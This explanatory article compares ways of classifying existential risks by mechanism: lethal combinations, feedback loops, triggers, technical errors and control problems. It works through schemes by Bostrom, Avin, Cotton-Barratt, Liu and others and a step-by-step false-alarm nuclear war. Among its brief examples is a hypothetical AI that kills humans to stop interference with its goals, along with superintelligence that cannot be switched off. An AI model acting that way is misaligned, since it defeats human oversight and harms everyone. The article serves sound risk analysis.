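# Classifying existential risks by mechanism: lethal combinations, feedback loops, small triggers, technical errors and control problems

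## Existential risk and what it means to sort risks by mechanism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual lists sort these risks by source, such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and badly designed artificial intelligence. A mechanism-based taxonomy sorts the same risks by how the harm comes about and reaches everyone. Risks with unrelated sources sometimes share a mechanism, and a single risk can involve several mechanisms that call for different precautions.

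### The basic terms

The usual meaning of "existential risk" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks of every size by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, while a worldwide recession is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable.

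Bostrom also ties risk to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because nobody could yet rule out that outcome. So a taxonomy can include a scenario before anyone knows whether it is possible.

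American law uses the term more narrowly. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which leaves out a permanent world dictatorship or a ruined planet with survivors. In an assessment for the US government by the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) also equate existential risk with extinction. They use "global catastrophic risk" for incidents that could significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale. The same scenario can therefore be existential on a philosopher's list but not on a government's, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing the two.

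A global catastrophic risk, in the more common usage, is a risk of very large loss of life worldwide. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity, today a little over 800 million people. Some use a much lower threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophe, and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. If the threshold counted only deaths, some existential risks would not qualify as catastrophic, because a stable tyranny could close off humanity's future while killing comparatively few people.

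Extinction means that no humans are left. Collapse is harder to define. Roman's *Theories and Models* reports the definition by Joseph Tainter, a scholar of ancient societies, as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. A society can lose much of its complexity while most of its members survive as farmers, so for global risks it is more useful to define collapse more strictly, as a rapid change after which the global system no longer keeps most people alive as it does now. Such a collapse may lead to extinction or to recovery.

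The remaining terms come largely from the study of ordinary disasters. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference, a hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death or damage. Vulnerability is the set of characteristics that make people or systems more susceptible to the hazard, and exposure is the presence of people and their property where it can strike. Mechanism is the causal pathway from the hazard to the final harm.

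An icy pavement shows the difference between hazard, exposure, vulnerability and mechanism. The ice is the hazard, and the people who walk on it are exposed. An eighty-year-old with brittle bones is more vulnerable than a teenager. The mechanism is the chain of events that leads from the ice to a death: someone slips and breaks a hip, weeks in bed weaken their lungs, and they die of pneumonia. Gritting the pavement reduces the hazard, grocery deliveries reduce exposure, and treatment for thin bones reduces vulnerability. Only someone who knows the mechanism would think to get the patient out of bed soon after surgery.

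Research on existential risk has traditionally focused mostly on hazards. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas instead built a typology around vulnerabilities and exposures.

### Sorting by source and sorting by severity

The familiar division by source separates natural risks from human-made ones, then splits the human-made ones by technology. This is useful because natural hazards have a long record from which to estimate their frequency, while new technologies do not. Bostrom, for example, cites an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every half million years. In *Classifying Extinction Risks*, Michael Anissimov, a writer on future technologies, uses this division to argue for dropping asteroids and gamma-ray bursts from short lists of risks, because the danger from nature is tiny and steady while the danger from technology is growing.

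A source label can cover very different things, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates four ways an AI disaster might begin: a system that pursues wrong aims on its own, people who use AI to do harm, failures inside organisations, and deployment under competitive pressure. These may have different causes and need different safeguards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that in cases of misuse, the system may work exactly as its designers intended. Better engineering of its goals would not help in such cases.

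Other schemes sort by outcome. Bostrom's has four categories, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. Bostrom's examples include nuclear holocaust, an engineered virus and an asteroid impact.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into what he calls posthumanity, a society of people whose minds and bodies technology has greatly enhanced. Exhausted resources could prevent a fallen civilisation from climbing back.
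- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable, for instance under a repressive world government.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably towards losing nearly everything of value, perhaps through evolutionary competition.

Anissimov objects that the scheme depends on posthumanity, a controversial idea that shuts out readers who are not interested in it. The scheme is also difficult to use for classifying scenarios because, as Bostrom acknowledges, deciding what counts as a shriek requires a view about which futures are desirable.

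The futurist Jamais Cascio avoided both problems with a scale of physical destruction. Its categories are listed below, with some of the examples Anissimov gives.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Regional Catastrophe | minor asteroid impact, local thermonuclear war |
| Human Die-Back | moderate asteroid impact, global thermonuclear war |
| Civilization Extinction | significant asteroid impact, worst-case global warming |
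| Human Extinction, engineered | targeted nano-plague, engineered sterility |
| Human Extinction, natural | major asteroid impact, release of methane from frozen deposits |
| Biosphere Extinction | massive asteroid impact, return of an "Iceball Earth" |
| Planetary Extinction | impact of an asteroid the size of a dwarf planet, nearby gamma-ray burst |
| Planetary Elimination | posthuman beings take the planet apart to build computers |

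Cascio also estimated the chances of recovery. *eschatological taxonomy* (2007), a blog post that reproduces his wording for the lowest two categories, describes a regional catastrophe as killing millions to hundreds of millions of people, with an "excellent" chance of human recovery. A die-back kills several billion or more, with a "moderate" chance. Most regional catastrophes would therefore fall below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, while a die-back would far exceed it. Anissimov would discard both categories because neither threatens the species. That is reasonable for a list of extinction risks, but a list of global catastrophes would then omit events that kill billions.

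Asteroids appear in six of the eight rows of Cascio's scale, and only their size changes. The scale also sorts by source at one point, splitting class 3, human extinction, into 3a for engineered extinction and 3b for natural extinction, although the outcome is the same. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with extinction risks, reproduces Cascio's numbering, which starts at 0.

### One hazard in all three schemes

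A classification by source groups nuclear war with other weapons as a human-made risk, which directs attention to governments, arsenals and treaties. Its place in a classification by severity is less stable. Cascio puts a local war at the bottom of his scale and a global one a step higher. Bostrom lists nuclear holocaust second among the bangs, which he orders roughly by probability, but he doubts that it would kill everyone. If the survivors never rebuilt, the same war would count as a crunch. Neither classification explains how the war could kill people in countries that no missile struck.

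Sorting existential risks by mechanism starts with asking how each one would cause a catastrophe. Under the nuclear winter hypothesis, smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, harvests fail across the world, and most of the victims starve. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, though other modellers expect less soot and milder effects. Tracing these steps helps identify the food supply as a place to intervene, so even people with no influence over nuclear arsenals can work on food reserves or ways to grow food in dim light.

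How a catastrophe begins also matters. Bostrom observes that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a significant risk of accidental war. More reliable sensors and more time to decide would help prevent a war started by a false alarm, but would do little to stop a government that had decided to attack. Both wars have the same source and could kill the same number of people, so only their mechanisms distinguish them.

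Mechanism classes therefore apply to particular scenarios of nuclear war, not to nuclear war in general. The main drawback of this approach is that it requires an account of what leads to what, and for many risks nobody has a good one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore keeps both kinds of analysis. It describes each risk by general attributes, which suggest broadly applicable precautions, and separately maps the risk's causal pathways to find specific precautions.

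Risks with different outcomes can also share a mechanism. Bostrom classes runaway global warming as a bang and describes it as a strongly self-reinforcing process. His shrieks include an upload, a human mind copied into a computer, which improves itself, becomes better at improving itself and ends up ruling everyone else. He calls that a positive feedback loop too. The two risks have little in common in their sources, and Bostrom puts them in different categories, but in both the time to intervene is before the loop speeds up.

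### Where mechanism sorting came from

In 2015, Alexey Turchin published a chart that was an early attempt to sort extinction risks explicitly by mechanism. While he was writing a Russian-language book about global catastrophe in 2008, a geologist and family friend who was reviewing it mentioned a technical project from his own institute. Turchin thought the device could become a means of killing everyone on Earth, though the geologist had not fully seen it that way. Turchin reasoned that if someone outside the field knew of such a thing, specialists elsewhere must know of many more.

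Turchin began a list of extinction risks and soon had about 100, though he did not consider all of them really dangerous. He then arranged them in a grid, with the basic mechanism of the risk on one axis and the historical period in which it could occur on the other. He based the future periods on Ray Kurzweil's forecast that exponential technological growth would produce "super technologies" by the middle of the century. He modeled the grid on the periodic table, hoping it would help predict new risks, and asked readers which risks were missing.

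The comparison somewhat overstates the grid's predictive power. Dmitri Mendeleev could leave gaps in his table and predict the elements that would fill them because chemical properties recur in a regular order. No known law connects mechanisms of catastrophe with periods of history, so an empty cell might mark a danger that nobody has thought of or a combination that cannot occur. Empty cells are still worth looking at, because they can prompt questions that would not come up when reading a plain list.

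An early reader objected that the chart mixed extinction with the collapse of civilisation, and that some entries, such as resource depletion, could not cause extinction. Turchin answered that he meant to show only extinction risks, but that collapse makes extinction more likely. He proposed a separate line at the bottom for such "second level risks". The proposal was sensible because a condition that makes a disaster more likely does not belong in the same row as the disaster.

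The researcher Michael Aird later gathered work of this kind in *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms*. It lists Turchin's chart alongside a classification by Avin and colleagues, a model of layered defences by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg that Aird considers probably the most useful, and Aird's own causal diagrams. Readers could use the diagrams, for example, to separate risks that pass through a distinct stage of collapse from risks that do not. Aird left out divisions such as AI against biology, which he thought were well established, and types of catastrophe, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's categories of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, which he treated as a separate matter. By leaving out both, he in effect drew the same distinction between source, outcome and mechanism.

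### Five working classes

The mechanisms that matter most for global catastrophes fit roughly into five classes. These classes are provisional, and another analyst could reasonably divide the mechanisms differently.

- A lethal combination consists of two or more hazards or conditions that humanity could survive alone and could not survive together.
- A feedback loop is a process whose effect strengthens its own cause, so that change feeds further change.
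- A small trigger is an event far smaller than the damage it releases from a system already under stress.
- A technical error is a fault, miscalculation or slip that makes a system depart from what its designers or operators intended.
- A control problem is a situation in which those responsible for a powerful system cannot steer it, correct it or stop it.

Some of these classes are similar to concepts in disaster research. PreventionWeb's "compound risk", in which hazards interact and do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, resembles a lethal combination but does not require each hazard to be survivable alone. A cascade, in which each failure causes further failures in connected parts or systems, is not a separate class here because any of the five can lead to one.

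The classes also overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cautions that many real AI risks combine several causes or are hard to categorise clearly, and the same is true of older dangers. A faulty radar reading is a technical error, but it can start a feedback loop if one government puts its missiles on alert in response, a rival does the same, and each side's precautions alarm the other. Bostrom's badly programmed superintelligence begins with a mistake in its goals and becomes a control problem once nobody can switch it off.

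## Choosing what to sort by: four published schemes compared

The five working classes are one way to sort catastrophes by how they happen. Four published schemes are detailed enough to apply to a hypothetical scenario, and each starts from a different part of the disaster. A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm shows the differences. In this scenario, a faulty early-warning system reports an attack, a government launches what it believes is retaliation, and smoke from burning cities ruins harvests around the world.

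### What breaks and how the damage spreads

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each scenario by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure worldwide, and the reason nobody prevented or contained it. In a large asteroid strike, for example, dust from the impact spreads around the planet and blocks sunlight for long enough to bring down the food system. People might be unable to prevent the strike because they lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

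A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The catalogue arranges these systems in a hierarchy of seven groups, starting at the bottom with physical and biogeochemical systems, then cells, organs and whole organisms, and finally ecosystems and "sociotechnological" systems such as food supply and health care. Human survival depends directly on the systems near the bottom, while those near the top keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks.

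Regional damage, such as a failed harvest, also needs a way to spread before it becomes a global catastrophe. Some events are large enough to affect the whole planet at once, and air and water can carry dust and toxins without human help. Human networks like air routes and the internet spread other threats. Replicators, such as viruses, computer worms and even some ideas, spread by copying themselves. These mechanisms often combine, as when an airline passenger carries a bacterium to another continent.

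Prevention fails for reasons ranging from one person's misjudgement to poor cooperation between states. The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima is an institutional example, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it.

The main table covers eight scenarios: asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and the sudden end of a geoengineering programme that had been cooling the planet. One axis lists critical systems and the other lists spread mechanisms. Each scenario's letter appears in the cells where that scenario would probably break the system through the mechanism. Colours show how many scenarios share a cell, from grey for none to red for three or more.

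The clearest result is that asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war have unrelated causes but could all block sunlight, cut food production and starve much of the world. Producing food without sunlight would therefore help against all three. Avin and colleagues add that a measure is not a priority just because it addresses several risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

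The colours also need to be read with some caution because the researchers picked the eight scenarios themselves, and three of them darken the sky. They acknowledge that critical systems overlap, such as ocean acidity and the carbon cycle, so dividing the systems more finely or coarsely would change the number of red cells.

A larger gap is that the table leaves out failed prevention. One pandemic might start because a government underfunded veterinary surveillance, and another because a pathogen escaped from a laboratory. If both break the same systems and spread in the same way, they occupy the same cells. Avin and colleagues discuss this difference but considered a three-way table too difficult to produce. Likewise, their table has one letter for nuclear war, whether it starts with a false alarm or a deliberate attack. The scheme works best for finding systems that need protection from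 many hazards and for deciding which experts to consult. It helps much less with preventing a particular disaster.

### Three chances to stop a disaster

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) bases its classification on the opportunities to intervene. People can prevent a catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or make humanity resilient enough to survive and recover. A risk must get past all three defences to cause extinction, so the paper gives each risk three labels: one for its origin, one for how it scales up, and one for its endgame, the way it reaches the last survivors or stops them from recovering.

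A risk with a natural origin, such as an asteroid, needs no human involvement. For other risks, the origin label depends on how many people cause the harm and on what they know and intend:

| | They do not foresee the harm | They foresee it but do not intend it | They intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen | Accident | Malicious |
| Many people | Latent | Commons | Conflict |

The boundary between few and many is blurred and lies between about a hundred thousand and a million people. An unseen risk usually comes from a new technology whose dangers its developers do not recognise. An accident involves a danger they knew about, such as the escape of an engineered pathogen. Latent harms tend to be slow or indirect, like those of asbestos, which came into wide use before people realised it caused disease. In a commons risk, people know about the damage but fail to coordinate, as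 they may with global warming. A malicious risk requires an intention to do harm, though not necessarily to cause extinction.

The scaling label depends on how much damage exists when people can first respond. If the damage is already global, the risk is "large". If it starts small and then multiplies in a few big jumps, the risk works by leverage. For example, a few people in a chain of command can set off a nuclear war. If the damage grows through many moderate steps, the risk is cascading. The typical example of a cascading risk is an epidemic, so the label covers more than cascades of failures.

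There are five endgame labels. The first three cover direct extinction, in which the catastrophe kills everyone. The other two are indirect.

- In a ubiquity risk, the harm is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. A gamma-ray burst that struck the entire planet would be one.
- In a vector risk, people carry the harm with them, as they do in a pandemic. It would still have to reach submarine crews, disaster shelters and isolated peoples.
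- In an agency risk, someone deliberately tries to reach everybody, and can anticipate the survivors' plans.
- In a habitat risk, the environment can no longer easily support human life, for example because dust prevents farming for many years.
- In a capability risk, society permanently loses an ability that it needs for long-term survival. A collapsed civilisation might never recover, and a later disaster could then finish it off.

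A disaster that killed 99.9999% of people would technically be indirect, because some would survive. But it would need a way to reach almost everyone, so an analyst should consider the direct labels too.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the labels to five examples:

| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
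| An asteroid causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering with its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The two nuclear wars share only the leverage label, so the scheme captures a difference that the table of critical systems misses. The labels for the AI example are less certain. The researchers chose "unseen" as its origin because nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way, and they allow that the scaling label might be "cascading" instead. Origin labels can also go out of date as people learn more. AI developers now discuss the danger openly, so "accident" is now the better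 label by the paper's definitions.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also compare their scheme with that of Avin and colleagues, which lists 45 critical systems. They prefer coarser classes that do not depend on which system fails, because natural and engineered pandemics might attack the same systems and still call for different policies. They regard the two schemes as complementary, because their own origin classes help identify good policies but do not explain why governments fail to carry them out, which Avin and colleagues address.

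The scheme is the best of the four for deciding when to intervene. Because it focuses on extinction, its main omission is existential catastrophes that humanity survives. For example, none of the endgame labels would apply to a permanent world dictatorship that left humanity alive.

### Multiplying three probabilities

The three layers also give a formula for the probability of extinction. Let c be the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe within some period, say by 2100. Let g be the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The probability p that the risk causes extinction is:

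p = c × g × e

The formula is exact only if g and e are conditional probabilities. Estimating e, for example, means assuming that a global catastrophe has already happened, and by then governments and hospitals may no longer function. An estimate based on how well they work today would probably be too low.

If, for example, c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 2%, then p is 0.1%, or one in a thousand. Cutting c by one percentage point lowers p to 0.09%, but cutting e by one percentage point lowers p to 0.05%, because it halves e. Halving c or g would have the same effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare relative changes, by asking which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times with their money.

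A funder should therefore usually divide a large budget among all three layers, though a small budget may do most good in a single layer. Suppose the first halving of e costs $10 million and the second costs $40 million, because the cheap measures have run out, while the first halving of c costs $20 million. A funder with $10 million should spend it all on resilience. With $30 million, the funder can halve both e and c, which divides p by four. Halving e twice would reduce p by the same amount but cost $50 million.

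The exception is when one of the probabilities is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. Any catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would almost certainly be global, so spending money on the response stage would achieve little. The money is better spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids and on securing food production.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out two limits of the analysis. It covers how to divide money between layers, but not between different risks. It also ignores interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread, which lowers g, but also delay research on a treatment, which raises e, so counting only the first effect would overestimate the benefit.

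### Starting from weaknesses

Liu, Lauta and Maas express existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, which resembles the formula above. Nobody has a unit for vulnerability or exposure, so their formula works more as a checklist than a calculation.

Liu and colleagues argue that an existential catastrophe does not require a hazard able to destroy humanity on its own, because a minor shock can bring down a system that is already fragile. They make an exception for hazards so extreme that vulnerability hardly matters, such as a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable.

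They sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them, partly using ideas from law:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the constant need for food, water and air.
- Passive vulnerabilities result from omission. Humanity has no alternative food source ready for a volcanic winter, for example.
- Active vulnerabilities result from negligence. Examples include security flaws in processors used all over the world, and vast plantings of a single crop variety that one disease could destroy.
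- Intentional vulnerabilities are ones that somebody maintains on purpose. Intelligence services, for instance, keep some software flaws secret so that they can exploit them later.

The passive and active categories also have subdivisions for built, institutional and cultural weaknesses. Exposure has four similar categories, which include cases where people knowingly accept danger. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans even though the city would remain unsafe.

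Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the false-alarm war an accident, while Liu and colleagues class the policy behind it, which keeps missiles ready to launch on warning, as an intentional vulnerability. Liu and colleagues cite the theorist Kenneth Boulding's argument that nuclear weapons would not deter anybody if they had no chance of going off. Both labels are reasonable, since nobody wanted the mistaken launch but governments chose a policy that made it possible. The intentional label draws attention to that policy, which would remain even with better sensors.

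This is the most useful of the four schemes for identifying whose decisions or omissions left people vulnerable, but its categories are harder to apply consistently. For example, Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, although misalignment usually means a system's goals differ from what its developers intended. They also list AI in general as an indirect exposure. Two analysts could easily put the same AI scenario in different categories.

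In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) also look beyond hazards but focus on a single "global system", the worldwide network of economic, social, political and cultural relations that most people depend on. They point out that many of the most worrying hazards, including nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI, come from within this system.

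This scheme has four components: hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Vulnerability is a property of the system, while amplification is the process by which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. The paper illustrates the effect of connections with a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The rope is the vulnerability, and the spreading fall is the amplification. In a real example from March 2021, one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

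Arnscheidt and colleagues think the global system is becoming more vulnerable for three reasons. It is more interconnected. For example, air passenger numbers rose from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019, which helps diseases spread. It is also less diverse, with much of the world's food coming from a few staple grains. Finally, people rely on technologies that no individual fully understands. These changes also have benefits, such as allowing one region to make up for a poor harvest in another, so simply reversing them could make smaller disasters worse.

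Latent risk is dormant now and becomes active only in some later state of the world. After a global collapse, for instance, survivors might not be able to industrialise again because earlier generations had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the same term for harm that many people cause without realising it. Asbestos fits their meaning but not the first, because it was already making people ill while its dangers were unknown.

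For the false-alarm war, the scheme is most informative about what happens after the launch. Global cooling and starvation amplify the damage, dependence on a few grains makes the world vulnerable, and the loss of easily accessible fuel threatens the recovery. But the scheme classes both accidental and deliberate launches as hazards, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on the whole system can obscure who is responsible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, for example. They also say that treating risks as hazards with probabilities works poorly when hazards trigger one another or develop slowly. For such cases they recommend a model that separates slow stresses, triggers and crises.

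### One risk or many?

Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that humanity faces one global catastrophic risk with many contributors rather than many separate ones. Lists of "existential risks" tend to treat a hazard as the whole risk, but the death toll also depends on vulnerability and amplification.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a stronger case against starting from hazards. They think it is a mistake to ask whether climate change, for example, is an existential risk, because hazards interact with each other, with vulnerabilities and with people's responses. They would instead ask how much a process raises the probability of extinction in a given state of the world, and through which pathways.

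They also reject Toby Ord's distinction between direct risks and "risk factors" that make other risks worse. In their view, people call a risk direct when they can tell a seemingly complete story about how it would kill everyone. They argue that this favours speculative hazards such as AI over better documented ones such as climate change, and that a field looking for one all-destroying hazard "will end up writing science fiction". Evidence about AI has grown a great deal since then, which weakens their example. But it is still easier to tell a story about a single cause than about several interacting ones, and a list of hazards can reflect that bias.

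Among volcanic risks, for example, Ord concentrates on super-eruptions, but Cremer and Kemp note that a smaller eruption could be catastrophic if it disrupted critical infrastructure and the damage spread to other systems. A list limited to eruptions above a certain size would miss such an eruption.

Keeping hazards separate still has practical advantages. Deflecting an asteroid and dismantling a warhead both reduce a hazard directly. Probability estimates also need a defined event, and nobody can estimate c, g and e without first specifying a risk. Vulnerabilities are hard to rank. Liu and colleagues include both greeting customs that spread disease and dependence on a few staple crops in their taxonomy, without indicating which matters more.

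Starting from the vulnerability makes sense when several hazards cause harm in the same way. Alternative foods, for example, would help after an asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war. They would help much less against a highly lethal virus, where starting from the hazard makes more sense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether working on specific risks, groups of risks or underlying weaknesses is most effective. The answer depends on costs and probabilities, so a classification cannot settle it.

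*What could go wrong?*, a post on the blog Existential Crunch, describes a 2023 report in which the United Nations disaster risk office combined the two approaches. The office examined 302 hazards and selected ten that could escalate to a global or existential catastrophe given certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

Arnscheidt and colleagues describe all four schemes as complementary, though they think theirs deals better with amplification and with where vulnerability comes from. Their verdict is not fully independent, because Anders Sandberg co-wrote both their paper and the one on three defence layers, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both theirs and the one on critical systems. An analyst can use several schemes on the same scenario, but a word such as "latent" or "cascading" may not mean the same thing in each.

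### Where the five classes fit

None of the four schemes has the same divisions as the five working classes. These classes describe different stages of a disaster. A technical error can start one and a feedback loop can make it grow, so a scenario can belong to both classes. Lethal combinations are the hardest to place in the published schemes, because Avin et al. and Cotton-Barratt et al. mostly classify one scenario at a time.

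The five classes also leave out things that the published schemes include. If terrorists release an engineered virus, its spread is a feedback loop, but none of the classes shows that the release was deliberate. They also do not distinguish between a disaster that kills most people and one that reaches everybody. Anyone using them for extinction risks should note whether people intended the harm and add one of the endgame labels.

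| Class | Avin and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Arnscheidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal combination | No match: scenarios that share a cell are alternatives, not joint events | No class: a catastrophe that weakens defences against the next one is a "risk factor" | Partial match: many minor hazards can add up, but the combination has no category | Amplification, when hazards do more damage together than separately |
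| Feedback loop | Partial match: replicators | Partial match: cascading, which also covers growth without a loop | No match | Amplification, which also covers growth without a loop |
| Small trigger | No match: the table has no entry for the size of the trigger | Partial match: leverage, which does not require a system under stress | A minor hazard meeting an existential vulnerability | Vulnerability and amplification together |
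| Technical error | Failure of prevention, which the main table omits | Accident or unseen, depending on whether people foresaw the danger | Usually an active, built vulnerability | Hazard, with no separate label for errors |
| Control problem | Failure of prevention or mitigation, with no separate label for loss of control | No single class: the AI example is unseen, leverage and agency | No single class: AI appears under both vulnerability and exposure | Hazard, with no separate label for loss of control |

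## Writing a scenario out step by step and assigning it to a class

The false-alarm war begins with a technical error, but that error does not explain why people starve in countries far from the fighting. Before choosing a label, an analyst should write the scenario out event by event and look at what connects the events. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the end state: extinction, collapse or a lesser catastrophe.
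2. List the events that lead from the first cause to that end state.
3. Mark the background stress, the trigger, the spread, the failed response and the failed recovery.
4. For each link, meaning the step from one event to the next, ask which mechanism carries it.

The first three steps draw on published tools for mapping crises. The test questions for the last step are a proposal, not an established standard.

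### Fixing the end state

The number of steps a scenario needs depends on its end state. Explosions alone can kill hundreds of millions of people. Collapse also requires a way to starve countries that no missile hit, and extinction requires a reason the survivors never recover.

The famine estimates by Xia and colleagues indicate roughly which end states are plausible for the false-alarm war. They simulated six wars that put different amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere, fed the resulting weather into crop and fishery models, and calculated how much food each country would have. Of the four cases shown below, the three smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest involves attacks on seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

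| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are percentages of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modelled countries in 2010. The smallest war falls below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, and the next two exceed it. Only the largest would clearly be a collapse. In that case, farmland cools by up to 15°C and crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. Roughly a billion people would still have food, so none of these famines would cause extinction.

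These figures assume that international trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain that normally goes to livestock. Xia and colleagues left out some measures that would save lives, such as greenhouses and hardier crops, and some problems that would cause more deaths, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Smoke can stay there for years, but rain soon washes it out of the lower atmosphere. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, most studies agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put enough there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear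 weapons generally do not. Ross argues that institutional interests have shaped these judgements, which may be true but does not settle how high the smoke would rise.

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. Its committee followed the causal pathway from the use of weapons through fires, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society, but ran no models of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any particular war. It found that scientists understand the climate link fairly well but know much less about how governments would use the weapons, how modern cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The uncertainty accumulates along the pathway, so an estimate of deaths from famine is much less certain than an estimate of cooling from a given amount of soot. A United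 Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in the table's largest war, partly because the committee assumes that each country would use only about 50% of its arsenal. But the number of warheads is a poor guide to the amount of soot. In the table, 500 warheads on Indian and Pakistani cities produce almost a third as much soot as the 4,400.

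If little soot reached the stratosphere, the false-alarm war might not meet the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The 360 million direct deaths in the largest case are about 5% of the world's population, though this leaves out deaths from fallout, disease and broken supply lines. An analyst who chooses collapse as the end state is therefore assuming that much more soot would get there, and should write that assumption down.

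### Listing the events

In 2020 the research group Convergence Analysis published a set of causal diagrams by Michael Aird, who developed the ideas with Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson. Aird started from the idea that the claim "bioengineering could lead to extinction" is too vague to be useful. Creating a dangerous pathogen does not necessarily cause a pandemic, and a pandemic does not necessarily lead to extinction.

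His diagram for dangerous technologies has six stages: people develop hazardous information, the information spreads, someone puts it to use, a harmful event occurs, civilisation collapses, and an existential catastrophe follows. Extra arrows show how a disaster could skip a stage. The scientists who develop a pathogen might release it themselves, so nobody else would need to learn how to make it. A laboratory leak would not require deliberate use. A disastrous physics experiment might kill everyone without civilisation collapsing first.

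These shortcuts matter because each precaution works at a particular stage. Limits on what scientists publish would not stop a leak from their laboratory, and a seed bank helps only if people survive to plant the seeds.

The full diagram also has starting points for natural events and for other risky human actions, such as a nuclear war in which advanced technology plays no important part.

How finely to divide the events is a matter of judgement. A sensible rule is to give an event its own line if something could stop the chain just before it. The false-alarm war then looks like this:

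1. A faulty early-warning system reports an attack.
2. Leaders believe the report and launch missiles.
3. They discover the mistake but cannot call the missiles back.
4. The other side fires back, and the war grows until thousands of warheads have hit cities.
5. Smoke from the fires reaches the stratosphere and the planet cools.
6. Harvests fail around the world.
7. Exporting countries keep their food, and importing countries run out.
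8. Most of humanity starves.
9. The survivors dwindle until nobody is left.

An analyst who has chosen collapse stops at the eighth event. One who has chosen extinction needs all nine.

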